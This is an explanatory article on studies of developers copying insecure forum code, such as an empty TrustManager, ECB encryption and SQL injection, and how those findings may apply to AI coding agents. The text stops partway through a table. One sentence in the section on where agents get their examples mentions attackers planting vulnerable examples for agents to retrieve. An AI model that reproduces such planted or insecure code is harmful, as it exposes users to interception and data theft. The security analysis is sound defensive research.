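# What studies of developers copying insecure code from forums teach about coding agents

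## How insecure example code gets into software

A snippet is a short piece of example code in a forum post, tutorial or documentation page that shows how to do one thing, such as encrypting a file or connecting to a server. Programmers routinely copy snippets into their own programs, often changing little more than the names. If a snippet contains a vulnerability (a flaw in code that lets an attacker do something the program should not allow), so does the copy, and the program's users have no easy way of knowing.

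Since about 2016, software engineering and security researchers have studied how often developers copy insecure code and why they trust the code they find. Much of this work concerns one website, Stack Overflow. AI coding agents now write a good part of the code, and they work from examples too, so the studies of developers seem useful for predicting how agents will behave. Whether a given prediction holds depends on why developers copy unsafe code.

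### How Stack Overflow works

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened Stack Overflow in 2008 as a question-and-answer site for programmers. A user posts a question about a specific problem, often including the code that fails, and other users post answers, many of which contain working code. In 2011, 92% of questions got an answer, and the median wait was 11 minutes. By June 2025 users had posted more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which anyone with a search engine could find.

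Users vote questions and answers up or down, and each post shows its score. An upvote earns the post's author 10 points of reputation, which unlocks rights such as commenting on and editing other people's posts. The person who asked can also accept one answer, which puts a coloured tick beside it and earns its author 15 points. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the tick means only that the answer worked for the asker. Some askers never accept an answer, and those who do may not move the tick when a better one arrives. Other readers see the tick too, and according to the site's FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, one benefit of accepting an answer is that it tells others the problem is solved.

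Neither an answer's score nor its accepted-answer tick shows that the code is secure. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) suspected that scores mostly reflect whether the code works, and pointed out that a user who spots a vulnerability can vote the answer down only once. The user can also leave a comment, edit the answer or post a better one. Only the edit changes the code that later visitors copy from that answer, and a warning in a comment isn't copied with it.

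### Why example code is often unsafe

People who answer forum questions want to show the one step the asker is missing, so they leave out whatever that step doesn't need to run, often including security. Among the Android answers that Fischer and colleagues examined were encryption routines of fewer than five lines that requested the cipher "AES" and specified nothing else. The software then defaults to ECB, a mode that turns identical blocks of input into identical blocks of output, so patterns in the data remain visible after encryption. A safe version has to name a better mode and generate a new random starting value for each message, which makes the example longer and gives the reader more to understand.

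A runnable example also needs values. Someone demonstrating encryption has to supply a key, and the quickest way is to type one into the code. Fischer and colleagues found keys such as "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey". If a developer copies this placeholder from the forum into a published app, anyone who takes the app apart can read the key. Other snippets leave the key size or the algorithm for the reader to fill in, so the same snippet can be safe in one program and unsafe in another.

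### A certificate error and the snippet that silences it

Apps normally connect to their servers over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Encryption is of little use if the app has connected to the wrong machine, so the server first presents a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate to vouch for it, and Android comes with a list of more than a hundred authorities that it trusts. A component called the TrustManager checks the certificate for the app.

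Suppose a developer writes an Android app that logs users in to a company server, and the first connection fails with the message "Trust anchor for certification path not found". *Security with network protocols*, a page in Google's official Android documentation, gives three possible causes. The authority that issued the server's certificate may not be on Android's list of trusted authorities, perhaps because the company runs its own authority. The server may have signed its own certificate. Or the server may have failed to send an intermediate certificate, which links its own certificate to an authority on the list. This last fault is confusing because desktop browsers keep intermediate certificates from earlier visits to other sites. The developer can therefore open the same address in a browser, see no error, and reasonably conclude that the app is the problem.

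The safe repair depends on the cause. For an unknown authority or a self-signed certificate, the developer adds the certificate to a settings file called the Network Security Config. For a missing intermediate certificate, someone has to fix the server. But a developer who searches the web for the error message may also find a repair that works in all three cases and needs no diagnosis. In Java it looks roughly like this:

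```java
TrustManager[] acceptAnything = { new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String a) { }
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String a) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() {
        return new X509Certificate[0];
    }
} };
SSLContext tls = SSLContext.getInstance("TLS");
tls.init(null, acceptAnything, null);
connection.setSSLSocketFactory(tls.getSocketFactory());
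```

Android calls `checkServerTrusted` with the certificates that the server has sent. The method is supposed to throw an exception, which stops the connection, if anything is wrong with them. Here the method is empty, so it never throws, and the app accepts any certificate from anyone. The last three lines install this TrustManager in place of the one that Android supplies.

The connection is still encrypted and the address still begins with "https", but nothing verifies who is at the other end. An attacker on the same public Wi-Fi network can tamper with DNS, the system that translates server names into network addresses, to direct the app to their own machine. That machine presents a certificate that the attacker has made in the name of the company's server. A working TrustManager would reject the certificate because no trusted authority signed it. The empty TrustManager accepts it, and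 the app sends the user's password over an encrypted channel to the attacker's machine. The attacker decrypts and records the password, then passes it on to the real server and relays the reply to the app. The app works as usual, so the user notices nothing. Security specialists call this a man-in-the-middle attack. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the underlying flaw as CWE-295, improper certificate validation.

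Ordinary testing does not reveal the flaw either. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security testing guides, has a demonstration app, *MASTG-DEMO-0054*, that uses an empty TrustManager to connect to a site with an expired certificate and gets a normal response. With the certificate check left on, the app would show the same "Trust anchor" error that sent the developer searching.

Android Developers warn that many websites recommend "a TrustManager that does nothing", and tell readers not to use one "even temporarily". Temporary use is risky because developers may forget to switch certificate checks back on after testing, as developers had in an earlier study by Fahl and colleagues, cited by Fischer and colleagues. In the forum answers that Fischer's team labelled by hand, every custom TrustManager had empty methods. One such snippet turned up in 180,388 Android apps, although commenters had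 posted warnings about it.

### Where coding agents get their examples

A developer who ran into this error today would probably not post a question about it. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, its busiest month. The old answers are still in circulation, though. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents said they search online for answers, and 70% said they ask an AI agent. The company says that AI overviews and chatbots still use its answers, and it sells licences for them to AI developers.

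A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, run commands, look things up and edit code over many steps. The model itself only produces text. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tools act on that text and add their output to the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes. An agent repairing the failed login might open the app's networking file, run the app, get the certificate error back as text, search for the message, change the file and run the app again. The developer may look closely at the result, or only check that the login now works.

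Most professional developers now use such agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, estimated that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily as of May–July 2026. JetBrains sells coding agents, but it reweighted the sample to correct for familiarity with its products.

An agent can reproduce example code from its training. AI companies train language models on very large collections of public text and code, so a model can write an empty TrustManager without looking anything up. An experienced programmer can also write one from memory, but may remember where the code came from or that somebody once objected to it in a review. When a model writes from training alone, its context doesn't include the original post or the post's score, date and comments.

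Retrieval, which means fetching documents or code examples into the model's context before it writes, is the closest equivalent to a developer's visit to Stack Overflow. A tool that returns the whole page includes the warning in the comments, but if it returns only the code block of the top answer, the warning is lost, as it is for a developer who scrolls straight to the code. An attacker could also plant vulnerable examples for agents to fetch, a possibility that Sun and colleagues mention but do not test.

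The remaining source is the project's own repository. Developers joining a project copy how their colleagues have done similar things, and agents likewise open neighbouring files to see how the project handles a task. If somebody pasted the empty TrustManager into one of those files years ago, it is now an example for whoever writes the next connection. Sun and colleagues found that agents write vulnerable code more often when the code around them is insecure. A single bad forum answer can therefore reach an agent three times, through the training data, through a web search, and through a copy that a developer made long before anyone used an agent.

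### When a finding about developers applies to agents

A finding about developers carries over to agents only if its cause is also present in agents, even when both produce the same flaw. If developers paste the empty TrustManager because the app then runs and no test fails, we would expect an agent that stops when the tests pass to do the same. If the cause is instead a lack of time or trouble understanding the documentation on certificate authorities, a remedy that helps developers, such as a clearer manual page, might do nothing for agents, because an agent can open the documentation in seconds and a current model can explain what a certificate authority is. If developers trust the tick beside an accepted answer, whether the finding carries over depends largely on how the agent gets the code, since code from training comes without a tick.

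Researchers have come at these causes with several kinds of study, and the studies differ in what they can establish.

| Kind of study | What the researchers do | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing copies | Use clone detection (an automatic search for code so similar to a given snippet that copying is likely) on apps and open-source projects | How far an insecure snippet has spread | Similar code may have a common source elsewhere, and the reasons for copying stay hidden |
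| Auditing the forum | Judge posted snippets secure or insecure, sometimes again years later | How much of the supply is unsafe, and whether votes, comments and edits improve it | An unsafe post may have few users |
| Experiments on developers | Give different groups different sources or examples for the same task | Whether the source causes the insecure code | The tasks are short, and nobody ships the result |
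| Interviews, surveys and trials on trust | Ask developers why they rely on code, or watch them work with and without AI help | Reasons, habits and misplaced confidence | People are often wrong about their own reasons |
| Comparing models with the forum | Put the same questions to a model and to the archive of answers | Whether a model's own code has the same flaws as the forum's | The same flaw can have different causes |
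| Experiments on models | Place a safe or an unsafe example in the context and compare the output | Whether the example causes the flaw | The researcher picks the example, where an agent would have to find it |
| Experiments on agents | Set the same task in secure and insecure surroundings | Whether agents that explore a project for themselves pick up its flaws | The results may hold only for the tasks and agents in the test |

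The most direct way to test for a shared cause is to run the same experiment on developers and agents, changing one factor while keeping the task the same. For the login app, researchers could give half of each group a project in which an older file already contains the empty TrustManager, give the other half the same project with a working one, and then read the `checkServerTrusted` method in the submitted code.

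## Studies that traced copied snippets into apps and open-source projects

Researchers who want to know how far code like the empty TrustManager has spread have to work backwards from finished software, because nobody watched the developers write it. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reviewed 42 security studies of Stack Overflow code, about a quarter of which also looked for the code in other software. Some used clone detection, which finds matching code whether or not the developer credited the source. Others searched for links to Stack Overflow posts, which some developers put in a comment beside the code they copied. Clone detection finds more code, but a link is better evidence that somebody copied it.

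### From forum posts to 1.3 million Android apps

Fischer and colleagues used clone detection. From the 29.5 million posts on Stack Overflow in March 2016, they kept those tagged "android", which left 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers. They then extracted the code snippets that called a security library, such as Java's libraries for encryption or TLS. Forum code often omits the lines that show which library a name belongs to, so they used a tool called JavaBaker to identify the library. They ended up with 3,834 distinct snippets, 1,360 from answers and 2,474 from questions.

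Two reviewers read all 1,360 answer snippets and labelled each one secure or insecure, and a third helped settle disagreements. Their rules were lenient, and they called a snippet insecure only if the flaw was obvious, such as a fixed key or a disabled certificate check. Snippets whose safety depended on a value the reader would fill in counted as secure, as did 342 snippets that used a security library for something unrelated to security. Even so, the reviewers labelled 420 snippets (31%) insecure.

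To label the question snippets, the team trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. It used only the words and symbols in each snippet, not what the code did. In the best of five test runs, it sorted 90% of snippets correctly but labelled 19 of the 84 insecure ones secure. The team had also trained it only on snippets from answers, and code in questions may look different. It labelled 741 of the question snippets insecure, which brought the total to 1,161 insecure snippets out of 3,834.

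The team then looked for these snippets in apps. Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, so they converted both the apps and the snippets into a common format. About 85% of the answer snippets and 67% of the question snippets could be converted. For each method (a named block of code that performs one task), they built a program dependency graph. Its nodes are instructions, and an edge connects two instructions when one uses data that the other produced. Renaming a variable or swapping two unrelated lines doesn't change the graph.

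Comparing millions of graphs node by node would take too long, so the team reduced each connected piece of a graph to a list of counts. For each type of instruction, the list records how many there are and the largest number of edges leaving any one of them. The similarity of two lists X and Y is the sum of the smaller counts divided by the sum of the larger counts:

J(X, Y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

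Suppose a list held only three counts. A snippet with four method calls, two new objects and one return has the list (4, 2, 1). An app with one extra method call has (5, 2, 1). Their similarity is 7/8, or 0.875. The team required at least 0.91, so this pair would not match. Short snippets can have identical counts by chance, so the team also required a match to contain all of the snippet's constants (fixed values such as "AES") and the same calls to security libraries.

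The empty TrustManager didn't fit this scheme because its three empty methods have no instructions and therefore no graph. The team matched them by name instead.

"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" (Fischer et al., 2017) searched 1,305,820 free Android apps, downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016, for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow. It found matches in 200,672 apps (15.4%), and 196,403 of those (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet. The apps with insecure snippets included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

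### What the 97.9% figure measures

The empty TrustManager appeared in 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with an insecure snippet. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.37% of those searched. Some apps had both, and subtracting the 43,941 from the total leaves 152,462 apps in which the empty TrustManager was the only insecure match. Without this snippet, Fischer and colleagues would have reported insecure code in about one app in thirty instead of one in seven.

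The balance between insecure and secure matches also depends heavily on what the code is for.

| Purpose of the code | Apps with an insecure match | Apps with a secure match |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |
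| Digital signatures | 0 | 15 |

For TLS, insecure matches outnumber secure ones by about 400 to 1, but this ratio is weak evidence about Android developers in general. The safe choice is usually to leave Android's own TrustManager alone, which leaves no certificate-checking code to match. The search therefore counted developers who had switched off certificate checking but missed nearly all of those who had left it on. Encryption with a shared key gives a fairer comparison, because every developer who wants it has to write some code. The numbers of secure and insecure matches there are nearly equal, and a single snippet that uses AES in the weak ECB mode accounts for 18,000 of the 21,239 insecure ones.

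The 97.9% also depends on which secure matches are counted. A total of 506,922 apps matched a snippet labelled secure, far more than matched an insecure one. Most of these matches were to code unrelated to security, so the team reasonably excluded them from the 15.4%, but this left few secure snippets for comparison.

About 14% of the free apps contained a TrustManager that accepts any certificate, which makes an app vulnerable whether or not the code was copied. The claim that the code came from Stack Overflow needs more evidence.

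### Which way the code travelled

Of the 200,672 matching apps, 198,347 contain code that also appears in a Stack Overflow question, but only 40,786 contain code that also appears in an answer. Insecure TLS snippets from answers match 22,040 apps, so the snippet found in 180,388 apps must come from a question. People who ask questions often post their own code, so some of these snippets may have gone from an app to the forum. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that developers are more likely to reuse code from answers than from questions. If so, the large share of question code in the apps is a reason to doubt that most of it came from the forum.

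The special rule for the empty TrustManager adds to the doubt. Java requires every custom TrustManager of this kind to have methods with those three names, and programming tools can generate empty versions for the developer to fill in. A developer who had never visited Stack Overflow could leave them empty, and the app would still match. The rule is good at finding vulnerable apps, but a match doesn't show that the developer copied the code.

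Fischer and colleagues say their method does not fully prove that the snippets came from Stack Overflow, since the forum posts and the apps could both have taken them from a third website. They think Stack Overflow is the likely source because it was the most popular forum and because the insecure snippets found in the most apps also had more views. Among snippets from questions, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 2,792 views, compared with 1,373 for the quarter found in the fewest. However, a common programming problem brings more visitors to a post and also leads more developers to write similar code, so we would expect some correlation even without copying.

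To establish the direction, somebody has to look for evidence beyond the similarity itself. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, did this by hand. They compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers, each at least ten lines long, with 111 open-source projects. Two clone detectors reported 2,289 similar pairs. Two of the researchers then read each pair along with the forum post, looking for phrases such as "copied" or "borrowed", and merged duplicates. This left 606 pairs:

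- 153 in which somebody had copied code from one of the projects to Stack Overflow
- 1 in which a project had taken code from Stack Overflow
- 109 in which the code on Stack Overflow came from another source, most often Java's own source code
- 65 in which the code was highly similar but nothing showed who had copied from whom
- 216 of boilerplate, meaning routine code that looks much the same in any program
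- 9 in which both pieces of code extended the same class or implemented the same interface (a fixed list of methods that a class must contain)
- 53 false alarms

The researchers wanted to study copying from projects to the forum, so they chose project versions from 2013 or earlier and forum posts up to January 2016. The 153 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't show that code usually flows in that direction. The way they sorted the 606 pairs is more useful than the ratio. Only 154 pairs came with evidence of copying between the forum and a project, even after the researchers had discarded snippets shorter than ten lines because so many were boilerplate. Under their rules, they would probably have classed the empty TrustManager as code that implements the same interface, not as a copy.

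Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues also asked 201 experienced Stack Overflow answerers where their code came from. Of the 200 who post code, 106 said they very frequently write it from scratch, 66 said they very frequently adapt the code in the question, and only 9 said they very frequently copy from open-source projects. An answerer who adapts the asker's code may fix the reported error but leave a security flaw, so readers see a working answer that is still insecure.

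Tutorials raise the same problem of coincidence. Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, typed six phrases into Google, such as "mysql tutorial" and "php search form", and read the top five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six of them allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form. The flaw looks roughly like this in PHP, a language for web servers:

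```php
$name = $_POST["name"];
$rows = mysql_query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '$name'");
```

The first line takes whatever the visitor typed, and the second pastes it into a database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` gets back every user in the database, because `'1'='1'` is always true.

The team turned each vulnerable snippet into a search pattern. They parsed the code into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest, and replaced every variable name and piece of text with a wildcard. The patterns preserved the flow of data, so a variable set in the first line still had to appear in the second. The team then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub. The patterns matched 820 times, and manual review confirmed 117 vulnerabilities. Eight of these, all in projects with very few followers, were replicas of code from one SQL tutorial on Google's first page of results.

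The other 109 had the same structure as tutorial code, which is much weaker evidence of copying. One pattern for SQL injection matched code that opened a file whose name came from the visitor, a different vulnerability with the same two-step structure. The developer probably didn't copy that code from a database tutorial. The eight replicas show that developers do paste vulnerable tutorial code into projects, but Unruh and colleagues can't say how often. Their patterns could also miss real copies, because one extra statement between two copied lines prevented a match.

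### Following links from GitHub to the forum

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, followed links from GitHub to Stack Overflow, which mostly avoided the problem of telling which way code was copied. They used a dataset that Baltes, Treude and Diehl describe in *SOTorrent* (2018). It holds every version of every Stack Overflow post and lists the GitHub files that link to each one. A developer who links to a post has at least read it. This method misses code copied without a link, and in a survey the team cites, about half of respondents had copied code without naming the post.

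The team found 72,483 C++ snippets in answers that GitHub files linked to, counting every version of every answer. Many were exact duplicates, so the team sorted the snippets into 2,056 groups and read one from each. Three graduate students trained in C++ security flagged 498 of these as possibly vulnerable, and a second round of review narrowed them to 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers. The work took 868 hours and involved a good deal of judgement. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A group of twelve students settled the first-round cases by majority vote.

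One of the 99 snippets generates a random string from a list of 62 letters and digits. C++ stores an invisible character after the list to mark its end, and the snippet mistakenly includes it as a 63rd choice. About once in 63 picks, the end marker goes into the string and cuts it short. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the program does with the string. The most common CWE entry among the 99 snippets was CWE-1006, "bad coding practices", which covers careless code that an attacker may not be able to exploit.

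Verdi and colleagues write in their summary that developers reused the 99 snippets in 2,859 GitHub projects, but the body of the paper gives 2,859 as the number of links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. Some of these links may not involve the vulnerable code, since a developer can link to an answer for its explanation, or copy a different snippet or a later version. The team searched the files for distinctive keywords from the vulnerable code and found 287 that seemed to contain it. They read these and found that developers had corrected the flaw in 34. The other 253 files, about a tenth of the published figure, contain good evidence of a copied flaw.

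The team then used a script to report 174 vulnerabilities to the projects. Fifteen developers replied. None disputed the flaw, but only two said they had fixed it, and eight kept the code because they did not expect anyone to reach it from the internet. Verdi and colleagues call this a dangerous assumption, since other people may reuse the code in an online program. Fourteen of the fifteen said that automatic checks of forum code would be useful, and many wanted a warning in the browser or by email. With so few replies, the answers mainly reflect the views of developers who were willing to discuss the problem.

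### Copies that miss the fix

A link also lets a developer go back to the post and see whether anyone has corrected it, though few seem to do so. When Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues compared snippets on the forum with the projects they came from, 100 of the 153 no longer matched the project's current code, and 10 of those contained bugs. One was a method from the data-processing system Hadoop, posted in 2009. Hadoop's developers rewrote it in 2013 because it could give wrong results when two parts of a program ran it at once, but the old version was still on Stack Overflow in 2017.

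Jallow and colleagues looked for projects that kept old code after someone corrected the forum post it came from. They compared 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript with 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Because the forum and GitHub both keep old versions, the researchers could discard any snippet that appeared on the forum only after the matching code was already in the project. This rules out some cases of copying from the project to the forum, though both could still have taken the code from an older source.

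Most pieces of project code resembled several snippets, about three on average, so the team had to choose the most likely original. They preferred a post that the file linked to, then the closest match, then answers over questions, and finally the more popular post. To test these rules, they hid the links for 315 pieces of code whose developers had named the source. The other three rules picked the right post in 304 cases.

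The team found outdated snippets in 2,109 projects, almost one in five. They only included snippets that somebody had edited at least once, so this figure overstates how often copied code in general goes out of date. They found no project that had adopted a later version from the forum. Most of the edits were unrelated to security. From the comments and edit notes, the researchers identified 26 posts with fixes for vulnerabilities or other bugs, and 43 projects that lacked those fixes.

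One of these fixes was to a Java snippet for handling XML, a text format for data. An XML file can make the program that reads it load other files, and an attacker can use this to obtain confidential ones. The developers of the search engine Apache Lucene-Solr added the snippet to their code in January 2012. A commenter on Stack Overflow pointed out the vulnerability years later, and somebody corrected the answer in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still had the uncorrected snippet when the researchers checked.

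A warning at the moment of copying would often have come too early, because nobody had yet commented on the flaw. This was true in 17 of the 29 cases that Jallow and colleagues could date, where the comment came on average 1,060 days after the developer added the code. In the other 12 cases, the comment had already been there for more than a year on average. Linking to the source didn't always help, since 13 of the 43 projects named the Stack Overflow post in their code and still missed the fix. Updating copied code automatically wouldn't be safe either. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow* (2025) notes that nobody systematically checks edits for security, so a newer version may even introduce a vulnerability.

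Maintainers responded much better to this team than to Verdi and colleagues, and 33 of the 43 projects contacted fixed the problem. The researchers had chosen popular, active projects, confirmed each flaw by hand and could point to an existing correction, which probably explains much of the difference. These maintainers seem to have been willing to fix copied code but unaware that it needed fixing.

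Uncorrected copies could also affect coding agents through the model's training data. Other GitHub users had copied the 43 projects an average of 1,085 times each, so a flawed snippet may be in hundreds of repositories while its correction is only in the forum post. A model's training data may therefore contain the flawed version far more often than the corrected one, unless the model's developer removed duplicates first.

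### What clone detection would miss in code written by agents

All of these methods work best when a developer pastes code and changes little, and a very small rewrite would be enough to make each search miss the copy. A coding agent that has read an example can write its own version, with the project's variable names, error handling and programming language, as easily as it can paste the original. Developers also rewrite examples, but this takes them time, and saving time is much of the reason they copy.

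| Study | What counted as a match | A rewrite that could hide the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | A similar dependency graph with the same constants and security calls | Writing `"AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding"` instead of `"AES"` |
| Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues | At least ten lines of nearly identical code | Shortening the code to nine lines |
| Unruh and colleagues | The same syntax tree and flow of data | Adding a statement between the copied lines |
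| Verdi and colleagues | A link to the post, then the same keywords in order | Leaving out the link |
| Jallow and colleagues | 83% similarity in Java and C, an exact copy in Python and JavaScript | Renaming the variables in a Python snippet |

None of these changes makes the code safer. In standard Java, `"AES"` and `"AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding"` normally select the same weak encryption. An agent could also add a line to `checkServerTrusted` that logs the certificate. The method would no longer be empty, so the special rule would not apply, but the method would still accept every certificate. Running Fischer and colleagues' pipeline on apps written by agents might therefore show much less copying than in 2017, even if the agents had reproduced every flaw.

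If clone detection found a match in an agent's code, the copy's origin would be harder to establish than in a developer's code. The agent might have taken the code from a web page, a file in the repository or its training data, where the same snippet may have appeared in many places. A link in a comment would help only if the agent had opened the page, since a model can also write a web address from memory.

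Agents are easier to study in one way, because software can record every page and file that enters the context. Suppose an agent opens a forum answer with a fixed encryption key and then writes code with its own fixed key. The researcher can tell from the log which came first, even if the two pieces of code have hardly a word in common. But the agent might have written a fixed key anyway. To find out, the researcher would have to run the same task again without the answer.

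## Audits of forum code, and what happened when they were repeated

A developer who can't tell a sound certificate check from a broken one can judge a forum answer by little except its score, accepted-answer tick, author and comments. Researchers have audited the forum to find out whether these signs help, comparing secure and insecure snippets by score, views, ticks and author.

### Votes, views and warnings

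Fischer and colleagues compared the scores and view counts of secure and insecure answers, using the Android snippets they had labelled. Secure answers had an average score of 4.8, only slightly above the 4.4 for insecure ones. The insecure answers had nearly twice as many views, 8,117 against 4,341.

As with questions, the insecure answer snippets found in the most apps had more views and slightly higher scores. The top quarter by number of apps averaged 11,915 views and a score of 7.21, compared with 7,805 views and 6.37 for the bottom quarter.

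Fischer and colleagues also report, surprisingly, that insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments were copied into apps more often than those without one. This shows that code with warnings still spread, but not that warnings encouraged copying. A busy page attracts more people who copy and more people who comment, and some of the warnings may have come after the copying. The only snippet the team give figures for in this comparison is the empty TrustManager, which had warnings and by far the most matches, so it may account for much of the result.

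Voters don't seem to have heeded the warnings either. Insecure answers with a warning had an average score of 15.5, against 6.2 for those without. That is 2.5 times as high, though the answers with warnings had only 1.7 times as many views. (These averages must come from a different set of snippets than the 4.4 above, since an overall average can't be lower than both of its parts.) The team found no warning that a later commenter had questioned.

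Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) audited Java answers more thoroughly in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They used question tags and calls to security libraries to find 25,855 snippets, then kept the 8,690 that appeared on the forum at least twice in similar form and labelled them by hand. Nearly two-thirds had nothing to do with security. The rest came from 1,429 answers, and 644 of these (45%) contained insecure code. Leaving out the unrelated snippets that the 2017 audit counted as secure raises its figure from 31% to about 41%, so the two audits roughly agree.

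Answers about TLS were insecure most often (355 of 505, or 70%). Some of these may have checked certificates properly, because the rules also counted a snippet as insecure if it specified "TLS" in Java without a version number, which could select the outdated version 1.0.

| | 785 secure answers | 644 insecure answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 |
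| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues' numbers better support the claim that a reader can't tell secure from insecure answers by their scores than the claim in their abstract that insecure answers received higher scores. Insecure answers averaged 14 and secure answers 5, but the p-value is 0.97. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if secure and insecure answers did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The test compares how the answers rank by score, not their averages, so a few famous posts with huge scores can raise an average without affecting the test.

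The difference in views is statistically significant but small. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the insecure one would have more views about 55 times in 100. Age may explain part of this, since the insecure answers were slightly older and had more time to be viewed.

The largest group of similar insecure snippets consisted of 32 answers with code that accepts any certificate, and 25 of them had no warning in either the answer or the comments. Of the other seven, one told readers not to use the code in production, and six had at least one comment about the vulnerability. In the 25 cases without a warning, a coding agent whose search tool returns the whole page, comments included, would be no better informed than a developer who read only the code.

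### Accepted answers

Of the 1,429 Java answers, 536 were marked as accepted, and 239 of those (45%) were insecure. The share was the same among all the answers, so accepted answers were no more likely to be secure. Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, had already found vulnerabilities in accepted answers. They read 503 threads by hand, mainly to learn what developers struggle with.

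*Dicos* (Hong, Woo and Lee, 2021) reached a similar result for C, C++ and Android code with an automatic detector, also called Dicos. The detector compares the first version of a post with the latest and looks for changes in calls to security-sensitive functions, in the control flow (the order in which the program runs its checks and branches), and in security-related words in the surrounding text. If at least two of the three have changed, it flags the post as insecure. It flagged 12,458 of the 668,520 posts that had more than one version, including 1.67% of the accepted answers and 1.99% of the others.

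These rates are low partly because Dicos can only find a flaw that somebody has already tried to fix. It would miss the empty TrustManager in a post that nobody had edited. The comparison between accepted and other answers is still useful if people edit both kinds equally often.

In *Snakes in Paradise?*, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) searched the text of 44,966 Python answers for functions known to be risky, such as those that can run any text they receive as code. They found at least one insecure practice in 9.8% of the 7,444 accepted answers and about 6.6% of the rest, or 7.1% overall. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that askers prefer insecure answers, since accepted answers may simply contain more code for a text search to match. The search also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the risky function.

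The share of insecure answers ranges from under 2% to 45% in these audits because each counts something different, but none of them found that accepted answers were clearly safer.

### Reputation

Reputation might seem a better guide, because it reflects years of answers and not one asker's test. In the Java audit, the authors of secure answers did have a higher average reputation, but Chen and colleagues classed the difference as negligible. They put more emphasis on "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points. These users had written 208 of the answers, and 71 (34%) were insecure. (Elsewhere in the paper the figures are 26 out of 72, or 36%.)

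A third of the trusted users' answers were insecure, which is a high rate for experts but lower than everyone else's. Subtracting the trusted users from the totals leaves 573 insecure answers out of 1,221, or 47%. A developer who took Java security code only from trusted users would therefore have run a somewhat lower risk, but one that was still far too high. For TLS, however, users who posted insecure answers had slightly more reputation on average than those who posted secure ones, though the difference was not significant.

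Experienced users can post insecure code without meaning any harm. One user with 27,700 points posted two nearly identical AES encryption snippets, one in the weak ECB mode and one in the safer CFB mode, because those were the modes the askers wanted. The answers did not mention that ECB is weak. Another user, an Android expert in the top 2% by reputation, posted nine insecure TLS snippets, apparently without knowing about the problem. Most users earn their reputation by answering questions about topics other than security.

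Rahman and colleagues adjusted reputation for how long each user had been on Stack Overflow and found no difference in reputation between users who posted secure Python answers and those who posted insecure ones. *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) found a similar pattern in 5,822 Python Gists, which are short pieces of code that people share on GitHub. About 31% contained at least one sign of insecure coding, and this had no significant relation to the author's reputation.

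One audit, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), did find that users with a higher reputation tended to post code with fewer weaknesses. It used Cppcheck, a program that looks for known kinds of coding mistake, to scan C and C++ answers. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the analysis on newer data, reputation explained only 0.1% of the variation in the number of weaknesses. They also repeated the Python comparison and again found no difference, although their printed p-value of 6.2 must be a mistake because a p-value can't exceed 1.

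### Six audits on newer data

An audit's results can go out of date because people add and edit posts, and because standards change, so that code can become insecure without anyone touching it. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 in the Java audit, six used the hash function MD5 and four used TLS 1.0, which developers still used widely at the time. Newer answers were not much better, though. In every year from 2008 to 2017, at least 41% of the answers in the sample were insecure.

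Jallow and Bugiel repeated six of the 42 studies in their review, using data about two to seven years newer. They chose the studies by Fischer, Hong, Rahman and Zhang, plus a later one from Fischer's group on Java cryptography and one by Campos, Smethurst and colleagues (2019) on JavaScript. They report that four gave significantly different results and that only the two on Java cryptography held up.

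| Code in the study | Original result | On newer data |
|---|---|---|
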